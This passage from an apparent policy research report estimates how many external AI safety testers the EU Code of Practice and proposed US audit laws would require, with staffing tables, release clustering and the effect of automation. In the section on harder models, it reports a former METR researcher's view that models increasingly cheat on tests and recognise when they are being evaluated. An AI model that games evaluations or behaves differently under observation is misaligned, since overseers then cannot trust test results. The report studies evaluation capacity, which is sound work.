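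Counting each regime's assessments separately would overstate demand. If each of the 18 new models in the central scenario were also counted once in each state for each of the three risks that the state laws share with the Code, the total would be 90 + 54 + 54 = 198, more than double the real number. One assessment can most easily serve all the regimes when the developer plans for the EU rules first, because the state laws set no qualifications for testers.

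Massachusetts could raise the number of assessments required under US rules above zero. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a section of the state's Mass Wins Act that would require independent catastrophic risk evaluations of models about every four months, as well as annual audits. Legislators were still negotiating the final text in November. If the section covered five to ten developers, and each evaluation covered one model for three risks, it would require 45 to 90 assessments a year. Developers could use many of the same tests to meet EU rules, but a four-month schedule won't always match their release dates.

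### From assessments to staff

An assessment takes about 12 person-weeks, not counting much of the preparation and reporting. The calculation below therefore assumes that a full-time tester can spend half of a 46-week working year, or 23 weeks, on the assessments themselves.

| Original calculation | Low | Central | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Assessments a year | 20 | 90 | 540 |
| Engagements, at 1.1 risks each | 18 | 82 | 491 |
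| Person-weeks, at 12 per assessment | 240 | 1,080 | 6,480 |
| **Full-time testers needed** | **10** | **47** | **282** |
| Testers needed at 6 to 20 person-weeks | 5–17 | 23–78 | 141–470 |

On the same assumptions, the 22 to 73 private testers could complete about 42 to 140 assessments a year. That is enough for the low scenario and possibly the central one, but far too few for the high one. Government institutes would add to this capacity if developers gave them access.

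Apollo Research spent three days testing GPT-6 Astra, an assumed 1.8 person-weeks of work. If every assessment took that much work, the central scenario would need only about seven testers. Estimates based on the legal text and on current practice therefore lead to very different conclusions about whether there is a shortage.

Other work will use some of the same people. Charnock and colleagues report in their September paper that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and that those of xAI and Microsoft have signalled support. METR's team at Anthropic is the size of about two and a half people. Teams of that size working all year at both Anthropic and OpenAI would require five full-time testers, or ten if xAI and Microsoft had them too. The AI Office would need about four more testers if it had two models a year tested for all four risks.

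### The shortage by risk

A total for all testers does not show shortages in particular fields, so the next table divides the central scenario among the four risks. The division rests on the assumption that half the upgrades need testing for cyber offence and half for loss of control, since upgrades often improve a model's programming and its ability to work alone.

| Risk | Assessments a year | Testers needed | Estimated private testers |
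|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weapons | 18 | 9 | 3–15 |
| Cyber offence | 27 | 14 | 3–15 |
| Loss of control | 27 | 14 | 12–28 |
| Harmful manipulation | 18 | 9 | None known |

The last column applies the earlier staffing assumptions to the organisations with a documented engagement in each field. It leaves out Gray Swan, which tests safeguards. The weapons figure is generous because SecureBio specialises in biology, while the risk also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

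Loss of control has the most testers, though embedded work will occupy some of them. Cyber offence has barely enough testers even at the top of the range. Harmful manipulation has the clearest shortage. The Code requires the test unless an exemption applies, but the named outside testers in the system cards examined above did no such work, and no private organisation has a documented engagement on it this year.

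### Staff numbers and recorded output

The staffing estimate is hard to reconcile with the work testers have completed. The five private organisations have nine known engagements on new models in 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute has two. The central scenario requires 82, more than seven times their combined total.

At 12 person-weeks each, the nine private engagements would have taken 108 person-weeks. The lowest staffing estimate, 22 full-time testers with 23 free weeks each, gives 506 person-weeks. The engagements would therefore have used about a fifth of the available time, and probably less, since several were short.

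Missing records, work that the Code would not count and overestimated headcounts could each explain part of the gap.

Access is another likely reason. Developers decide who can test their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out, so the number of completed tests depends partly on how many they allowed. METR writes in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it evaluates models partly "to pilot third-party evaluator arrangements", and a pilot's output is not a reliable measure of the most an organisation can do.

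METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that there was far more work than METR could cover, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview. Her account and the staffing estimate can both be true, because METR does much else besides testing new models. Capacity for assessments under the Code is probably well above the recorded dozen or so and below the 140 at the top of the staffing estimate. If testers published how many requests they turned down for lack of staff, it would be much easier to tell a shortage of people from a shortage of access.

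### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input | Range | Assessments a year | Testers needed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Evaluators per risk | 1 to 2.5 | 90–225 | 47–117 |
| Providers | 5 to 12 | 75–180 | 39–94 |
| Person-weeks per assessment | 6 to 20 | 90 | 23–78 |
| Releases per provider | 2 new models, to 4 new models and 3 upgrades | 48–114 | 25–59 |
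| Risks per release | 2 for a new model and 1 for an upgrade, to 4 and 2 | 54–108 | 28–56 |

The number of evaluators per risk affects the result most. The AI Office could settle much of this uncertainty by stating whether one evaluator is enough. If it asked for two, demand would double to 180 assessments and 94 testers, which is more testers than would be available even under the high staffing estimate.

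The range for providers probably overstates how much the number of providers affects demand. Each extra provider in the table releases as many models as the existing ones, but a company that joins late usually has less computing power and releases fewer models. Most of the extra providers are also non-signatories, which may refuse to use outside evaluators.

Of the factors in the table, the time per assessment has the largest proportional effect on staffing, although it does not change the number of assessments. The top of its range requires more than three times as many testers as the bottom. To judge whether there are enough testers, regulators therefore need to know how long tests take as well as how many models are coming.

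### Busy months

The central scenario's 1,080 person-weeks, spread evenly over 46 weeks, would keep about 23 people busy. But releases cluster. Four of the 13 models counted earlier came out in February 2025, and if the central scenario's 18 new models clustered the same way, five or six would come out in one month.

Five releases, each tested for four risks by teams of three, would occupy 60 people at once (5 × 4 × 3). Teams of four would bring that to 80. The five private organisations have an estimated 65 to 145 technical staff between them. If the true number is near the bottom of that range, a busy month could take nearly all of them away from research and other projects. Cyber offence alone would need 15 to 20 people at once, but the only private cyber tester with a documented engagement this year may have as few as ten technical staff.

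A queue would form even if the annual total looked manageable. One team of three can complete about 11 four-week assessments in a working year. If five models arrive together and the team assesses them one at a time, it finishes the fifth after 20 weeks. Few developers would delay a release that long when a competitor has just released a model.

Early booking would help, but testers need a nearly final version of the model, and developers often change launch dates. Developers' own staff can also cause delays, since the engineers who would help a testing team are likely to be busiest just before a launch. Charnock and colleagues warn in their January paper that wider access for outsiders could strain capacity inside the companies.

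### When a search finds nobody

A shortage of testers reduces enforceable demand, because signatories that search for a qualified outside tester and find none are excused from outside testing. If no testers were qualified to assess harmful manipulation, 18 of the 90 assessments in the central scenario would not take place. Signatories would complete the other 72 and could still comply fully. Counting only completed evaluations would therefore make supply appear to meet demand.

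The estimate of 90 is too high as a count of the evaluations companies must buy this year, since the Code does not require tests that nobody can perform. But the full 90 is the better guide to how many testers to train.

The exemption also weakens the incentive to pay testers more. A signatory that can't find a tester can release its model anyway instead of raising its offer, unless the AI Office rejects searches made on unattractive terms.

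The same rule helps new testers once they qualify. If a new organisation can test for harmful manipulation, signatories will find it harder to claim that nobody is available, and up to 18 assessments a year could then go ahead. The organisation only has to persuade companies that it is qualified to do the test, not that the test is worth having. This makes the market less risky to enter than it would seem from the number of completed tests.

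A shortage could reduce voluntary testing too. In its safety framework, OpenAI promises outside evaluation of certain models only "when available and feasible", and only if the company decides a release needs deeper testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the framework 25% on having outsiders replicate evaluations, partly because OpenAI does not commit to it.

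### Whether more money would bring in more testers

Barnes doubts that money is the main obstacle to finding more testers, although higher fees should attract more people if companies have to buy more tests. METR advertises salaries of up to $503,000 and can raise the funds it needs, she told Business Insider, but can't find enough suitable people. She would like to make her 35-person organisation many times larger.

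Her evidence is strong for METR, but METR may be unusual. It does specialised work on loss of control and accepts no payment from developers, so we can't infer from it how a commercial tester would respond to steady paid work. More than 70 organisations joined the AI Office's evaluation workshop in 2024, which suggests that many people have at least some interest in the field.

The evaluators' experience is the bigger problem. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one", with very few people able to answer the technical questions. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs standards for AI audits, called continuous auditing very intensive but not insurmountable. Both were discussing the wider work of auditing companies, which requires a wider range of skills than running a single test.

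The cost is small by the industry's standards. At METR's top salary, 47 testers would cost about $24 million a year, excluding overheads and computing. METR alone attracted about $71 million in funding commitments in six months. The central scenario would require at most 25 testers more than the lowest staffing estimate, which seems achievable within a year or two if those testers have the right specialities. The high scenario would require at least 209 more than the highest estimate, and fees alone are very unlikely to produce that many experienced testers quickly.

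Governments will also recruit. The experts who led the drafting of the Code proposed increasing the AI Office's safety unit to 100 full-time staff, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The unit had 36 people in July, so it would need 64 more. If a third of the new hires were testers, that would be about 21 people, almost as many as the low estimate for all five private organisations. interface suggests that the EU and its member states should use grants and competitions to build outside capacity. This funding would help most if it paid to train new testers.

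A new audit law could also give independent organisations time to expand. US Representative Sara Jacobs told Irwin that a bill she is drafting with Representative Don Beyer would have the government do some of the checking in the meantime. The Code, by contrast, does not require anyone else to do the test when a provider cannot find an external evaluator, though the AI Office may choose to.

### Automation and harder models

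AI tools can already do part of a tester's job. If they halved the staff time per assessment to six person-weeks, the central scenario would need about 23 testers, close to the low staffing estimate. Brundage and colleagues recommend automating audit procedures wherever feasible, partly so that auditors can repeat them as systems change.

Newer models are also harder to test. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when someone is evaluating them. A tester then has to read what the model did, work out whether the score is genuine and perhaps design a more realistic test. Many models score so highly on routine cyber tests that the results no longer distinguish between them. If these problems raised the average to 20 person-weeks per assessment, the central scenario would need 78 testers.

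Automated analysis needs checking too. Charnock and colleagues write that the AI agents METR and Redwood Research used in the OpenAI investigation were often unreliable, so the investigators still had to decide which results to trust.

Computing power could become the next limit. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a case in scientific machine learning where training one model takes 12 hours on a single chip, but evaluating a new design takes 80 such runs and costs about $2,400. Frontier models cost vastly more to train than to test, but a small evaluator could still run out of computing power before it runs out of staff.

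Automation will probably save the most work on routine tests of upgrades, where a team can rerun an existing test. If it cuts each of those to 3 person-weeks, but new models become harder to test and take 15 each, the central scenario would take 18 × 3 + 72 × 15 = 1,134 person-weeks, slightly more than before, and need about 49 testers. Automation would make a large difference only if it also worked on the most capable new models, where testers have the least experience of what can go wrong.
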